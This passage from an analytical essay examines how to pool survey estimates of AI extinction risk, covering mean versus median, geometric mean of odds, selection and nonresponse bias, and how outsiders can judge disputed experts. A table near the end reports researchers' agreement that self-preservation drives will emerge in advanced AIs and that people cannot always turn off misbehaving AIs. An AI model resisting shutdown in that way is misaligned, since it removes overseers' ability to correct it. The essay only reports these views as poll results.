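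The benefit also depends on how accurate the second population is. Suppose its errors are unrelated to the first population's, but its members' typical error is twice as large. Weighting the two populations equally then produces a pool worth only eight people from the first population, which was worth ten alone. Giving the second population a fifth of the weight instead would make the pool worth 12.5. But to choose that weight, the organiser would need to know how accurate each population is about a catastrophe that has never happened.

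## Extreme answers and the gap between mean and median

After choosing whose answers to count, an organiser still has to combine them into one number. In ESPAI's 2023 round, using the mean instead of the median would more than triple the result. Among the 1,321 AI researchers who answered the general version of the extinction question, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

The median is the middle answer when the answers are ranked from lowest to highest, and the mean is their sum divided by their number. They differ so much here because a probability can't go below zero. A researcher's answer can be at most five percentage points below the 5% median, but up to 95 points above it. When the median is near 50%, answers have about equal room on either side, so the mean and median can be close. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026)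 surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk in which Soares argued that advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Before the talk, the median answer was in the 40–60% range and the mean was 50.5%.

Chance doesn't explain the gap between ESPAI's mean and median. The 1,321 answers had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points, so the standard error of the mean is about 0.6 points. The 2022 round had almost the same median and mean, 5% and 15.7%, with only 149 answers to the same question.

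### How AI researchers' answers are spread

In 2023 ESPAI respondents gave these probabilities to the worst of the five long-run outcomes of high-level machine intelligence, "extremely bad":

| Probability of an extremely bad outcome | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | 42% |
| 5% to just under 10% | 20% |
| 10% to just under 25% | 28% |
| 25% or more | 10% |

The answers bunch near zero and at round numbers. If 42% of people gave less than 5% and the median is exactly 5%, then at least 8% must have answered exactly 5%.

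The general version of the extinction question has a longer upper tail. Its median answer is 5% and the middle half of its answers spans 19 percentage points, so the lower quartile is between 0% and 5% and the upper quartile is between 19% and 24%. The lower half of the answers contributes at most 2.5 points to the mean of 16.2%. The upper half therefore contributes at least 13.7 points, so its average answer is at least 27%.

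The share of extreme answers can grow while the median stays the same. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) reports that the share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 50% chance rose from 3% in 2016 to 9% in 2022. The median was 5% both times. The answers from that 9% account for at least 4.5 points of the 2022 mean of 14%. AI Impacts also warns against the common misreading that a median of 5% means 5% of researchers expect disaster.

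ESPAI's questions about timing produced similar gaps. Tom Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 data in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024) and reports that respondents gave a median probability of 2% and a mean of 12.3% to machines being able to do every occupation within 20 years. For 2080 and 2100, the fitted forecasts form two clusters, one near 0% and one near 100%, so an average of about 50% would describe almost nobody's opinion.

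### Ten answers and four rules

Suppose ten people give the probabilities 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 90%. The median is 5% and the mean is 18.4%. A trimmed mean leaves out a fixed share of the answers at each end before averaging. Dropping the lowest and highest answers here gives a trimmed mean of 11.7%.

The geometric mean of odds works with ratios. The organiser converts each probability p to odds, o = p / (1 − p), multiplies the n odds together and takes the nth root:

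G = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

The pooled probability is then G / (1 + G). Averaging the natural logarithms of the odds and converting back gives the same result. For the ten answers, the logarithms average −2.80, which gives odds of 0.061 and a probability of 5.8%.

Changing one person's answer shows how differently the rules behave:

| Change to the ten answers | Median | Trimmed mean | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
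|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 11.7% | 18.4% | 5.8% |
| 0.1% becomes one in a million | 5% | 11.7% | 18.4% | 3.0% |
| 0.1% becomes exactly zero | 5% | 11.7% | 18.4% | 0% |
| 90% becomes 99% | 5% | 11.7% | 19.3% | 7.2% |
| 90% becomes 99.99% | 5% | 11.7% | 19.4% | 11.0% |

Changing the most optimistic person's answer from one in a thousand to one in a million barely affects the arithmetic mean, but it nearly halves the estimate based on the geometric mean of odds.

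### Treating everyone as possibly right

If the organiser thinks that one of the n respondents has the right probability, and that each is equally likely to be that person, the organiser's own credence should be the mean of their answers, also called the linear pool with equal weights. The mean is also the number to use when calculating expected loss. If a catastrophe would cause a loss of L, the average of the ten people's expected losses is L times the mean of 18.4%, not L times the median of 5%. A government that would stop AI development at a 10% risk would therefore stop if it used the mean and continue if it used the median.

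But under this assumption, one person's answer of 90% accounts for nine of the mean's 18.4 points. An organiser who thought this person had only a 2% chance of being right, and divided the other 98% equally among the remaining nine people, would get a weighted mean of 12%.

Means have another advantage, which is that they add up. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) lists both statistics for the five long-run outcomes:

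| Outcome | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 23% | 10% |
| Good on balance | 29% | 25% |
| Roughly neutral | 21% | 20% |
| Bad on balance | 18% | 15% |
| Extremely bad | 9% | 5% |
| **Total** | **100%** | **75%** |

One of the five outcomes has to happen, but their medians add up to only 75%. Anyone who reads the medians as a forecast has to scale them up to total 100%, which raises the 5% for disaster to 6.7%. The mean is also higher than the median for an extremely good outcome, at 23% compared with 10%, so a writer who quotes the mean for disaster should quote it for that outcome too.

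### Resisting careless and strategic answers

The best argument for the median is that a few bad answers can't move it far. Some people type 50% when they mean they have no idea, and others may exaggerate to get attention for a cause. In a survey of 1,321 people, one exaggerated answer would barely change the mean, but if one in 20 people answered 100% instead of 5%, the mean would rise by almost five points.

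Careless answers of 50% probably don't explain the whole gap between ESPAI's mean and median. If everyone else averaged 5%, a quarter of respondents would have had to answer 50% to produce the mean of 16.2%. The upper quartile is only about 20%, so nearly everyone above it would have had to answer 50%.

One extreme answer moves the mean more in a small sample. At the start of the XPT, one superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2030 at 21.9%. If the other 87 had all said zero, the mean would have been 0.25%, or 2,500 times the group's final median.

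The median resists extreme answers, but this also means it stays the same however serious the minority's view is. If 51 of a government's advisers put the probability of catastrophe at 0% and 49 put it at 90%, the median is 0% and the mean is 44%. A government that acted on the median would ignore nearly half of its advisers.

Trimming is a compromise between the mean and the median that drops the highest and lowest answers, as diving competitions do with judges' marks. This makes sense in diving because competent judges mostly agree, so an unusual mark suggests bias, but competent people disagree enormously about AI. Trimming 15% from each end of the answers at the Summit on Existential Security would remove almost everyone who said 70% or more, solely because of what they believe. Trimming also lowers the mean of the ten answers, because dropping the 90% alone takes it from 18.4% to 10.4%,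 while dropping the 0.1% alone raises it only to 20.4%.

### Confident optimists and exact zeros

Supporters of the geometric mean of odds think the other rules waste information. Adamczewski gives the example of two people who say 1% and 10%. If the first says 0.1% instead, the mean only falls from 5.5% to 5.05%, even though that person's estimate is now a tenth of what it was. The geometric mean of odds falls from 3.2% to 1.0%.

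The geometric mean of odds also handles new evidence consistently. When people learn something that is k times as likely if disaster is coming as if it isn't, they should all multiply their odds by k. The geometric mean is then also multiplied by k, so updating the pooled odds directly gives the same result. With the mean of the probabilities, updating before averaging can give a different result from updating after. Suppose two people say 1% and 50%, and then learn something that doubles their odds. Their new answers average 34%, but updating their original average of 25.5% gives 41%.

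The drawback is that confident people get far more influence than cautious ones. In practice this favours optimists, because the lowest answers are much closer to zero than the highest are to 100%, although a respondent who agreed with Yampolskiy's 99.99% could nearly double the estimate in the example. In the XPT, about 5% of the nonzero answers on extinction by AI by 2100 were one in a million or lower, and the lowest was about one in 100 billion. The highest answer at the summit was 95%.

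The rule breaks down if anyone answers exactly zero, because a single zero makes the whole product zero, whatever everyone else answered. A single answer of 100% likewise makes the aggregate 100%, and if a sample contains both, the result is undefined. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* counts ten zeros among 161 forecasts of nuclear extinction, in addition to the XPT's seven for extinction by AI, and leaves the zeros out of its averages.

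If answers of zero are left out, someone can lower the pooled estimate more by giving a tiny probability than by saying there is no risk. If the most optimistic of the ten people says zero and the organiser drops that answer, the other nine pool to 8.8%. If the same person says one in 100 billion, the answer stays in and the pooled estimate falls to 1.0%.

The organiser could instead replace every answer below some floor with the floor itself, which is one form of what statisticians call winsorizing. If the lowest of the ten answers is zero, the choice of floor largely decides the result:

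| Lowest answer the organiser accepts | Pooled probability |
|---|---|
| 1% | 7.6% |
| 0.1% | 5.8% |
| One in a million | 3.0% |
| One in 100 billion | 1.0% |

For this reason, Adamczewski rejects winsorizing for a headline result. He also found that, for ESPAI's timing answers, the ordinary mean roughly matches a geometric mean of odds that raises answers below 10% to 10% and lowers answers above 90% to 90%. This is a fair criticism of the mean, since a person who says 1% presumably doesn't want the organiser to treat it as 10%.

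The geometric mean of odds suits ESPAI poorly, even without the zeros. AI Impacts acknowledges that many of the survey's answers of 0% and 1% might stand for tiny fractions of a percent, and that this makes no difference to the median and almost none to the mean. It would greatly change the geometric mean of odds, which would depend mainly on how people who see very little risk rounded their answers. The method is easier to defend when forecasters have practice with small probabilities and answer in odds.

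Adamczewski chose the median for the timing data, but had very low confidence that it was better than the mean. He was much surer that published results should include the range of the middle half of the answers. For ESPAI's general extinction question, that range would show that a quarter of researchers said about 20% or more, which readers can't learn from the median (5%) or the mean (16.2%).

### AI researchers and specialists under both statistics

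The choice of statistic also changes how far apart two populations seem. In the 2026 summit survey, the specialists' median of 25% was five times the AI researchers' median in ESPAI, but their mean of 34.1% was only about twice the researchers' mean. The questions differ, since the summit question covered any cause and ended in 2100. ESPAI's hundred-year version has a deadline closer to 2100 and a mean of 14.4%, which gives a ratio of means of 2.4.

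The means are closer than the medians because many AI researchers answered much as the specialists did. The middle half of the answers at the summit ran from 14% to 50%, so the most worried quarter of AI researchers would not have stood out there. How far those researchers' answers were above 5% affects the mean but not the median.

Whom to count therefore matters less to someone who uses means. If an organiser raises the specialists' weight from 10% to 50%, a pool of the two medians more than doubles, from 7% to 15%, while a pool of the two means rises from 18% to 25%. Switching from medians to means at a 10% weight raises the estimate more than increasing the weight to 50% does with either statistic.

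### Telling noise from knowledge

No formula can determine whether someone who says 90% has misread the question or understood something that others have missed. The organiser has to find out more about the answer, most easily by checking it against the same person's other answers.

ESPAI gives some reason to doubt the extreme answers. In 2023, Grace and colleagues discarded timing answers from 206 of 2,752 respondents who gave a machine a lower probability of existing by a later date than by an earlier one. On the extinction questions they discarded only two answers, both outside the range from 0% to 100%. But the mean for extinction was about seven points above the mean for extremely bad outcomes, which include extinction, and nearly everyone had answered both questions. Either some of the high answers on extinction are too high, or the same people's earlier answers on extremely bad outcomes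 were too low.

The discrepancy is also new. In 2022 the two means were 14% and 15.7%, close to what consistent respondents would give. AI Impacts changed the order of some questions in 2023, which may have contributed. The anonymised answers are public, so a researcher could check whether the respondents who put extinction at 50% or more also contradicted themselves.

An organiser can also ask people again later to see whether their answers change. Kestin and Soares surveyed 89 people before and after the hour-long event, and 35 changed their answer, 29 of them upwards. Among those who had known little about the subject, 60% moved up and nobody moved down. Of the ten self-described experts, two moved down and none moved up. An answer that shifts that much after one talk probably didn't rest on much knowledge. But an answer that stays the same isn't necessarily well informed, because an expert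 may be stubborn, and the main speaker argued for only one side. A better test would give both worried people and sceptics the best case against their own view.

Asking people how confident they are helps less than one might expect. Confidence rose most among the newcomers at Harvard, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, even though they had learned about the subject only an hour earlier.

Asking people for their reasons is more revealing, and organisers should do so at both ends of the range. Someone who says one in a million could be asked how likely it is that her reasoning contains a mistake. If she admits a 1% chance, and thinks the risk would then be 10%, her answer should be at least 0.1%, a thousand times what she said. Someone who says 99% has only 1% left for all the ways things might go well, including a halt in AI progress, a successful ban and a technical solution. Either person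 may have a good reply. For example, a researcher who has tested an unreleased system may know something that justifies an unusual answer, and an organiser who trimmed it could discard the most useful response in the survey.

Since follow-up interviews cost money, the organiser should choose whom to interview based on the statistic used to combine the answers. For a mean, the highest answers matter most. If the person who said 90% misread the question and their answer is removed, the mean of the other nine is 10.4%, while their median is still 5%. For a geometric mean of odds, the organiser should start with the people who said almost zero.

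## Who enters the samples and who answers

Follow-up interviews only reach people who answered in the first place. Before someone's probability becomes part of an aggregate estimate, they have usually joined a field, received an invitation, replied to it and finished the questions. Worried people may be more or less likely than others to get through each stage, and the effects multiply. If W worried and U unworried people get through a stage at rates a and b, the ratio between them changes from W/U to

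(W/U) × (a/b)

Suppose that 900 of 1,000 people put the chance of extinction at 2% and the other 100 put it at 30%, for an average of 4.8%. If the more worried people are 1.5 times as likely to get through each of the four stages, their ratio to the others rises from 1:9 to about 5:9. The final sample then averages 12%, even though no single stage is badly skewed.

### Who joins the field

Joining is probably the most selective stage for safety research, because few people spend a career on a danger they consider remote. Suppose the 1,000 people are AI researchers, and that 1% of the unworried group and 30% of the worried group move into safety work. The safety field then has nine people who say 2% and thirty who say 30%, and its average is

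(9 × 2% + 30 × 30%) / 39 ≈ 23.5%

This is almost five times the average of the whole population, although nobody has learned anything or changed their mind.

Studying the risk could produce the same figures. Suppose that 927 of the researchers originally said 2% and 73 said 30%, and that 39 moved into safety work for reasons unrelated to their opinions. Of these, 36 said 2% and three said 30%, roughly the same proportions as among all the researchers. After studying the risk, 27 of the 36 changed their answer to 30%. The safety field again has nine people at 2% and thirty at 30%, and the people outside it give the same answers as in the previous example.

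| Average credence | If worried people joined | If study changed minds |
|---|---|---|
| Future safety researchers, before joining | 23.5% | 4.2% |
| Safety researchers, now | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| Everyone else, now | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Whole population, now | 4.8% | 4.8% |

To distinguish the two explanations, an organiser would have to question researchers early, perhaps as doctoral students, and question the same people again years later. Most surveys of AI researchers don't do this, but Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey, described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), included a panel of earlier respondents as well as new ones.

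The organiser would also have to track people who leave. If six of the nine unworried safety researchers return to other work, the field's average rises to 27.5% without anyone changing their mind. If people did become more worried after joining, the evidence or their new colleagues might have persuaded them.

Grace and colleagues faced the same problem in ESPAI. Respondents who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 9% for extinction or disempowerment, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about them. The researchers acknowledge that selection may explain the difference.

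### Sceptics who stay away

In the model, 891 of the 900 unworried researchers never join the safety field, so few people have a professional reason to write up the best case for an estimate of 2%. Newcomers then read a literature written mostly by worried people. If it persuades them, their credences rise through study, but selection shaped what they studied. People who care mainly about AI's present harms are also likely to work outside the safety field, often in AI ethics.

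Selection can lower estimates too. Someone who thinks AI may kill everyone has a good reason not to build it, and Kestin and Soares mention career choice as a possible reason AI researchers might underestimate the danger. Suppose 9,000 students put the chance of catastrophe at 2% and 1,000 put it at 30%, for an average of 4.8%. If 10% of the first group and 5% of the second become AI researchers, the researchers' average is about 3.5%. A sceptic who discounts safety researchers' estimates because of who joins their field should treat AI researchers' estimates with some of the same suspicion.

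Superforecasters earn their title through accuracy, whatever they think about AI, but their views on AI can still lead some of them to leave the group. A forecaster who decides that the risk is 20% may well take a job in AI safety, and the next survey may count her as an expert. Suppose 90 superforecasters say 0.4% and ten say 20%. If five of the ten leave, the mean drops from 2.4% to 1.4%, while the median stays at 0.4%. Such departures are therefore unlikely to explain the superforecasters' low median in the XPT.

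The tournaments that awarded the title may matter more. On many short-term questions, the safest forecast is that nothing dramatic will happen, so the title may go disproportionately to people who tend to expect continuity. They may be right about AI too, but a record on such questions can't show that.

### Who gets an invitation

AI Impacts invites people to ESPAI based on their publications, but selection for the XPT and the summit survey depended more on the organisers' judgement and contacts.

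To find experts for the XPT, the organisers contacted university departments, research labs and organisations that work on existential risk, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. Hundreds of people expressed interest. Two analysts independently reviewed their publications and work histories, and a third settled disagreements. They chose 80 experts: 32 on AI, 15 on existential risk in general, 12 on biological risk, 12 on nuclear risk and nine on climate change.

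About 42% of the experts but only 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good and has long treated AI as a major threat. In the previous year, 44% of the experts and 11% of the superforecasters had spent more than 200 hours working directly on causes related to existential risk.

Such ties could account for part of the gap between the two groups. Suppose that people who have attended a meetup average 10% and everyone else averages 2%, whether or not they are experts. The experts would then average 0.42 × 10% + 0.58 × 2% ≈ 5.4%, and the superforecasters 2.7%. The ratio between the two means would be largest, at 4.7, if everyone without such ties said zero. The AI experts' median for extinction was eight times the superforecasters', but medians can differ by more than means, so this calculation doesn't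 prove that something else contributed to the gap. Attending one meetup is also a weak tie. The organisers could learn more by comparing experts who had attended with those who hadn't.

The survey results from the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, which the Centre for Effective Altruism runs, led to an open dispute. One critic objected that the organisers had chosen attendees partly because they shared views common in effective altruism, then given them memos by prominent people from the same circle, polled them, and presented the results as the opinion of leaders in the field. The critic guessed that this circle accounts for about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety.

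An organiser replied that the point about selection was fair for an event about existential risk, but that the critic exaggerated the memos' influence. The organisers recommended some memos at first, but soon ranked them by attendees' votes. Many attendees had probably completed the survey before reading any, and many had thought about the questions long before.

Another commenter thought this reply missed the point, because several camps care about existential risk and disagree with each other. They include the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), campaigners for a pause in AI development, academic machine learning researchers and people at Anthropic. The commenter proposed checking whether the organisers had invited the strongest critics of the consensus from each camp, and guessed that the summit would get a middling score.

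The memos probably had little effect on the median of 25% for extinction or disempowerment. The disputed memos argued for more work on the risk of people using AI to seize power, which is more relevant to the survey's questions about priorities. The choice of whom to invite matters more, but nobody knows whether it raised or lowered the median. The median would probably have been higher with more guests from MIRI and lower with more academics.

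### Who replies

For ESPAI's 2023 round, AI Impacts collected about 21,800 authors' names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. Of these addresses, 1,607 failed, and 2,778 of the remaining 18,459 people answered at least one question. That is a response rate of 15.0%. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) list two of the other surveys in this table, and *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) covers ESPAI's first round:

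| Survey of researchers | People who took part | Response rate |
|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, 2016 | 352 | 21% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 524 | 20% |
| ESPAI, 2022 | 738 | 17% |
| Michael and colleagues, 2022 | 327 | 5% |
| ESPAI, 2023 | 2,778 | 15% |
| University College London, 2024 | 4,260 | 4% |

The London figure would be 7.6% if it counted everyone who started, as ESPAI's does.

AI Impacts tried to recruit researchers regardless of their opinions. In a pilot, it offered $50 to one random group of 1,003 researchers and nothing to another. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so AI Impacts extended the offer to everyone. The survey took a median of 16 minutes. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", but it included links to earlier rounds and some of the organisers' names and affiliations, so a curious recipient could have discovered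 that the survey covered extinction.

Recognizing the organizations behind the logos on an invitation doesn't seem to have made much difference to whether people replied. In 2022 Grace sent invitations with various combinations of logos, including those of Oxford University and MIRI. AI Impacts reports that 8% to 9% of people replied to each version before any reminders. Grace was trying to increase the response rate rather than run a careful experiment, but if MIRI's logo had made people much more likely to reply, the difference would probably have been noticeable.

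AI Impacts also looked up public information about 369 people who had replied in 2023 and 589 who hadn't:

| Group | Likelihood of replying, relative to the average | Opinions of those who replied |
|---|---|---|
| People in industry | 61% | Same median for extinction as academics, 5% |
| Women | 66% | Less extreme expectations, good and bad |
| People with at least 1,000 citations | 69% | 59% gave an extremely bad outcome at least 5%, compared with 58% of everyone |
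| People in Asia | 84% | Median of 10% for extinction among those who studied there, compared with 5% for North America and Europe |

Correcting for these differences would barely change the result, and including more people from Asia might raise it. But AI Impacts could check only characteristics that appear in public records. A worried professor and a sceptical one may have the same job, nationality and number of citations, so the comparison would not show if only the worried one had replied.

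Some people do refuse because of their opinions. Dietterich turned down ESPAI after reading the questions. A decade earlier, a conference speaker told Müller and Bostrom that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that they then sent personal emails to 28 randomly chosen people who had not replied, and got three more answers. These three did not expect advanced AI to arrive unusually late, but they can't represent the 25 who still refused. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people a link to explain why they were declining. Only twelve used it, and two of them mentioned effects they expected this kind of research to have, such as drawing attention to long-term risks instead of systemic problems.

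### What the silent researchers could change

If r is the response rate, the average for everyone invited is

r × (respondents' average) + (1 − r) × (non-respondents' average)

In 2023 the mean for extinction or disempowerment was 16.2% on ESPAI's general question. If the silent researchers would have averaged 1%, the whole field averages 0.15 × 16.2% + 0.85 × 1% ≈ 3.3%:

| Average among silent researchers | Average for the whole field |
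|---|---|
| 1% | 3.3% |
| 5% | 6.7% |
| 10% | 10.9% |
| 16.2% | 16.2% |
| 30% | 27.9% |

A larger survey would have the same problem if 85% of people still did not reply.

Researchers who did not respond could average 1% only if selection into the survey was very strong. At most a tenth of them could then put the risk at 10% or more, compared with 47% of respondents. That would mean at least 45% of the researchers who put the risk that high responded, and no more than about 9% of the others did. It is hard to see how an invitation that mentioned only AI progress could have produced a fivefold difference.

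Commenters on AI Impacts' announcement of the 2023 results debated how strong the selection could be. One critic wrote that response rates below about 70% generally raise concerns about bias, and that several medical journals won't publish surveys with rates below 60%. A defender wrote that if worried researchers were three times as likely to reply, the share of researchers who put the risk at 10% or more would be about 20% instead of 40%. The defender would find even a twofold difference surprising, since the largest differences in response rates between demographic groups were about 1.5-fold.

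If the respondents who answered below 10% averaged 2%, the rest must have averaged about 32%. If people in the higher group were three times as likely to respond, the mean for the whole field would be about 9%. If they were 1.5 times as likely, it would be about 13%. Both are still substantial probabilities, but 9% is little more than half the published figure.

A smaller response bias than AI Impacts suggests could put the whole field's median below ESPAI's 5%. In 2023, 57.8% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, and 42.2% gave it less. If people in the more worried group were more than 57.8/42.2 ≈ 1.37 times as likely to reply as the others, the median for the whole field would be below 5%. It would probably still be close to 5% if the ratio were only slightly above 1.37.

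AI Impacts' best reply is that the median probability of extinction was also 5% among respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. These people are unlikely to have taken part to warn the world, so this is good evidence that committed worriers did not produce the result. It is weaker evidence that the result was not skewed by sceptics staying away, because a researcher who has barely considered the subject can still think a survey about the future of AI is a waste of time.

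A higher payment might persuade some of the nonrespondents to answer. The critic suggested offering $100 to a random 4,000 researchers instead of $50 to everyone. Grace answered that she had tried $100 the year before and that, if anything, it had lowered the response rate. The FAQ nevertheless suggests paying some respondents much more than $50 to measure the bias. AI Impacts could also compare the answers that its two pilot groups gave before it extended the payment to everyone. If the people who took part only for money were much less worried than the volunteers, the majority who didn't answer probably are too. But with perhaps a few hundred answers, this comparison would detect only a large difference.

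### Who finishes

Hardly anyone abandoned ESPAI because of its questions about extinction. About 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any, but they could see only the first three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. Of those who answered at least one question in 2023, 95% reached the end. On average, 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it. The median would still be 5% in the worst case AI Impacts considered, in which the least worried 5% left early and the least worried 5% of the rest skipped the final extinction question.

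The XPT lost far more people, because it took months of work instead of 15 minutes. About 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, who were used to tournaments. One reader of the results suggested that experts who persist with such an unusual project may be especially open to unorthodox ideas, including arguments for catastrophe. The experts who left may also have been the busiest, or those who found the debates tedious, as some participants did. The organisers could test the first explanation by comparing the initial forecasts of experts who stayed and experts who left.

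### An audience at Harvard

The audience that Kestin and Soares surveyed in March 2026 shows how selective a sample can be. About 180 people came to the evening talk, which the organisers had advertised mainly to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences and a bookshop's mailing list. The talk was about Soares and Yudkowsky's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so people who thought the idea absurd had little reason to attend. Before the talk, the 89 people in the main analysis gave an average estimate of 50.5%, compared with 16.2% for ESPAI's respondents on the question that Kestin and Soares adapted.

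Selection doesn't explain all of that difference. Kestin and Soares told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which should raise the answers. They also had people choose from seven ranges, five of them above 20%, instead of writing in a number. ESPAI's respondents answered more than two years earlier and were AI researchers, whereas half of the Harvard audience worked outside academia and another 15% had retired.

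Another question was worded identically in three surveys, which makes the comparison cleaner. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of US voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Opinion may have changed since those two surveys, and only four of the 89 audience members were undergraduates, but the audience was clearly not typical of either group.

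Before the talk, people who knew a lot about AI risk were no more worried than people who knew little. It may be that study doesn't raise credences, but who chose to attend could also have hidden a connection. People who knew little probably came only if the title already worried them, while experts might have come out of professional interest.

After an hour of argument, the audience's mean estimate rose by about six points, to 56.9%. But 40 of the 129 people who filled in the first survey did not complete the second. If all 40 had kept their original estimates, the average rise would have been 4.4 points.

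## Choosing reliable experts without relying on their views

An organiser could try to hand-pick the most reliable people, so that the estimate doesn't depend on who happens to be invited and who responds. But the organiser's judgment of who is reliable may depend on what they already believe about AI. Organisers who think the danger is real see a researcher who dismisses it as not having understood the problem, while those who think it is imaginary see a researcher who fears extinction as gullible.

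Suppose 100 people have equally good qualifications on paper. Half put the chance of catastrophe at 1% and half at 30%, so their average is 15.5%. One organiser treats taking the risk seriously as a sign of competence and picks 45 people who say 30% and five who say 1%, for an average of 27.1%. Another treats it as a sign of error and picks 45 people who say 1% and five who say 30%, for an average of 3.9%. Each organiser can then claim that the most competent people agree with them, but only because they used their own belief to choose the panel.

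Circular selection is usually hard to spot because organisers don't list a particular view of the risk among their criteria. One organiser may ask for people who have engaged seriously with the arguments, but assume that anyone who has done so would be worried. Another may ask for people with sound scientific judgement, but assume that such people don't fear extinction.

### What an outsider can check

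The supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book advises readers to judge the arguments about AI for themselves. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* calls that approach extremely unpromising when experts disagree, because their training gives them a large advantage over everyone else. The alternative is to judge the experts. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use to choose between two of them:

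- the arguments they give for their own views and against their rivals'
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- what other experts think of their competence, including any formal credentials
- their interests and biases
- their track records

A novice usually can't check the technical claims in an argument, but can see whether one side keeps answering objections while the other has no reply. Goldman thinks this is some evidence of greater expertise, though he warns that a polished debater can give the same impression without it. This test doesn't help much with AI, where both sides have answers ready. Eight weeks of debate in the 2023 adversarial collaboration barely changed either side's estimates.

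Counting supporters works only if they reached their opinions at least partly on their own. Let H be the claim that AI is dangerous, X the event that one expert endorses it, and Y the event that another does too. After hearing both experts, a novice should multiply the odds of H by

[P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)]

If the first expert is three times as likely to warn of a danger that exists as of one that doesn't, her warning triples the odds that the danger exists. But if the second expert repeats her opinion 80% of the time, whether she is right or wrong, the likelihood ratio for his agreement is 0.8/0.8 = 1, so it adds no evidence. In May 2023, as Field mentions, many of the best-known figures in AI signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. How much weight a novice should give to the number of signatories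 depends on how many of them would have refused to sign if the others had been wrong. The same applies to a group of sceptics who all got their arguments from LeCun.

Goldman argues that credentials are also a kind of agreement, because established experts award them to people who have mastered the methods and accept the basic claims that those experts consider fundamental. Examiners for a doctorate in machine learning probably never asked about catastrophe, so the degree is fairly neutral on the question, but for the same reason it is weak evidence that someone can judge the risk. A fellowship in AI safety is more relevant, but the people who award it already think the risk is worth devoting a career to.

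To show how interests can bias experts, Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 5% of company-funded studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 38% of those with nonprofit funding. A novice who knows that only one of two experts has a stake in the conclusion should trust the other more. AI developers and safety researchers both have a stake. Goldman worries more about biases that a whole field shares, for example when its members habitually overstate their evidence to attract funding. Praise from colleagues is then weak evidence that an expert is reliable, because they share the bias.

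Goldman considers track records perhaps the best evidence of expertise, because non-experts may later be able to check claims that only experts can judge today. Few people can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether it happens. Forecasts of extinction cannot be checked this way. Nobody would be left to check after an extinction, and if humanity survives until 2100, a forecast of 5% may still have been right. Track records would therefore have to come from seed questions, whose answers can be checked, but skill on those may not extend to forecasting catastrophe.

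### When people disagree about nearly everything

Goldman's novice has no opinion of her own, but most organisers and all the experts have one. Christensen, in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, asks how such people should treat those who disagree with them. Suppose two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic split a restaurant bill, and one gets $43 and the other $45. The first can't reasonably say, "It's $43, so you must have made a mistake this time." Christensen therefore proposes a principle called Independence, under which people assessing someone else's opinion on a question should not rely on the reasoning behind their own.

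Under this principle, a safety researcher can't discount a sceptic's estimate on the grounds that he underestimates AI. She can still discount it if he has never read the main papers or was drunk when he gave it.

When two people disagree about almost everything related to AI, it is less clear what one may use to judge the other's reliability. Christensen discusses a case from the philosopher Adam Elga, in which Ann and Beth disagree about abortion and many connected moral, religious and factual questions. To assess Beth independently, Ann would have to set aside her views on all of these. Elga thinks this would leave Ann with no definite opinion about Beth's reliability, so she can't count Beth as a peer, someone as likely as herself to be right.

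Experts on AI are in a similar position. On Field's scale of agreement from 1 to 5, the few safety researchers' averages differed from those of academics on several connected questions:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics |
|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 |
| Existing machine learning paradigms can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 |
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 |
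| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 |

Christensen thinks Ann would still have some basis for judging Beth, because she would know that Beth is intelligent, honest and familiar with the arguments. Likewise, a safety researcher can recognise that an academic reasons well about statistics. Christensen also suggests that people need to set aside only the steps they dispute. In the adversarial collaboration, both sides expected AI to outperform people in nearly every economically relevant field by 2100, so each could use that belief to assess the other.

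Repeated disagreement can even justify trusting oneself more. Christensen imagines that 99% of almanacs are right 98% of the time, and the remaining 1% are right only 1% of the time. A woman who is certain that she owns a good one compares it with a stranger's on unrelated yes-or-no facts. After one disagreement, the chance that hers is right about that fact falls from 98% to 60%. After a second, the chance rises to 93% for each of the two facts, because the stranger's almanac is probably one of the bad ones.

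A safety researcher might reason in the same way that a sceptic who rejects several of her beliefs is unreliable. But the sceptic can conclude the same about her if he is just as sure of his own judgement. The inference also requires the questions to be unrelated, and Field found that answers to these questions cluster, so four disagreements may amount to little more than one. An organiser who doesn't know which side is reliable learns only that at least one side is badly wrong.

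### The man in the foil hat

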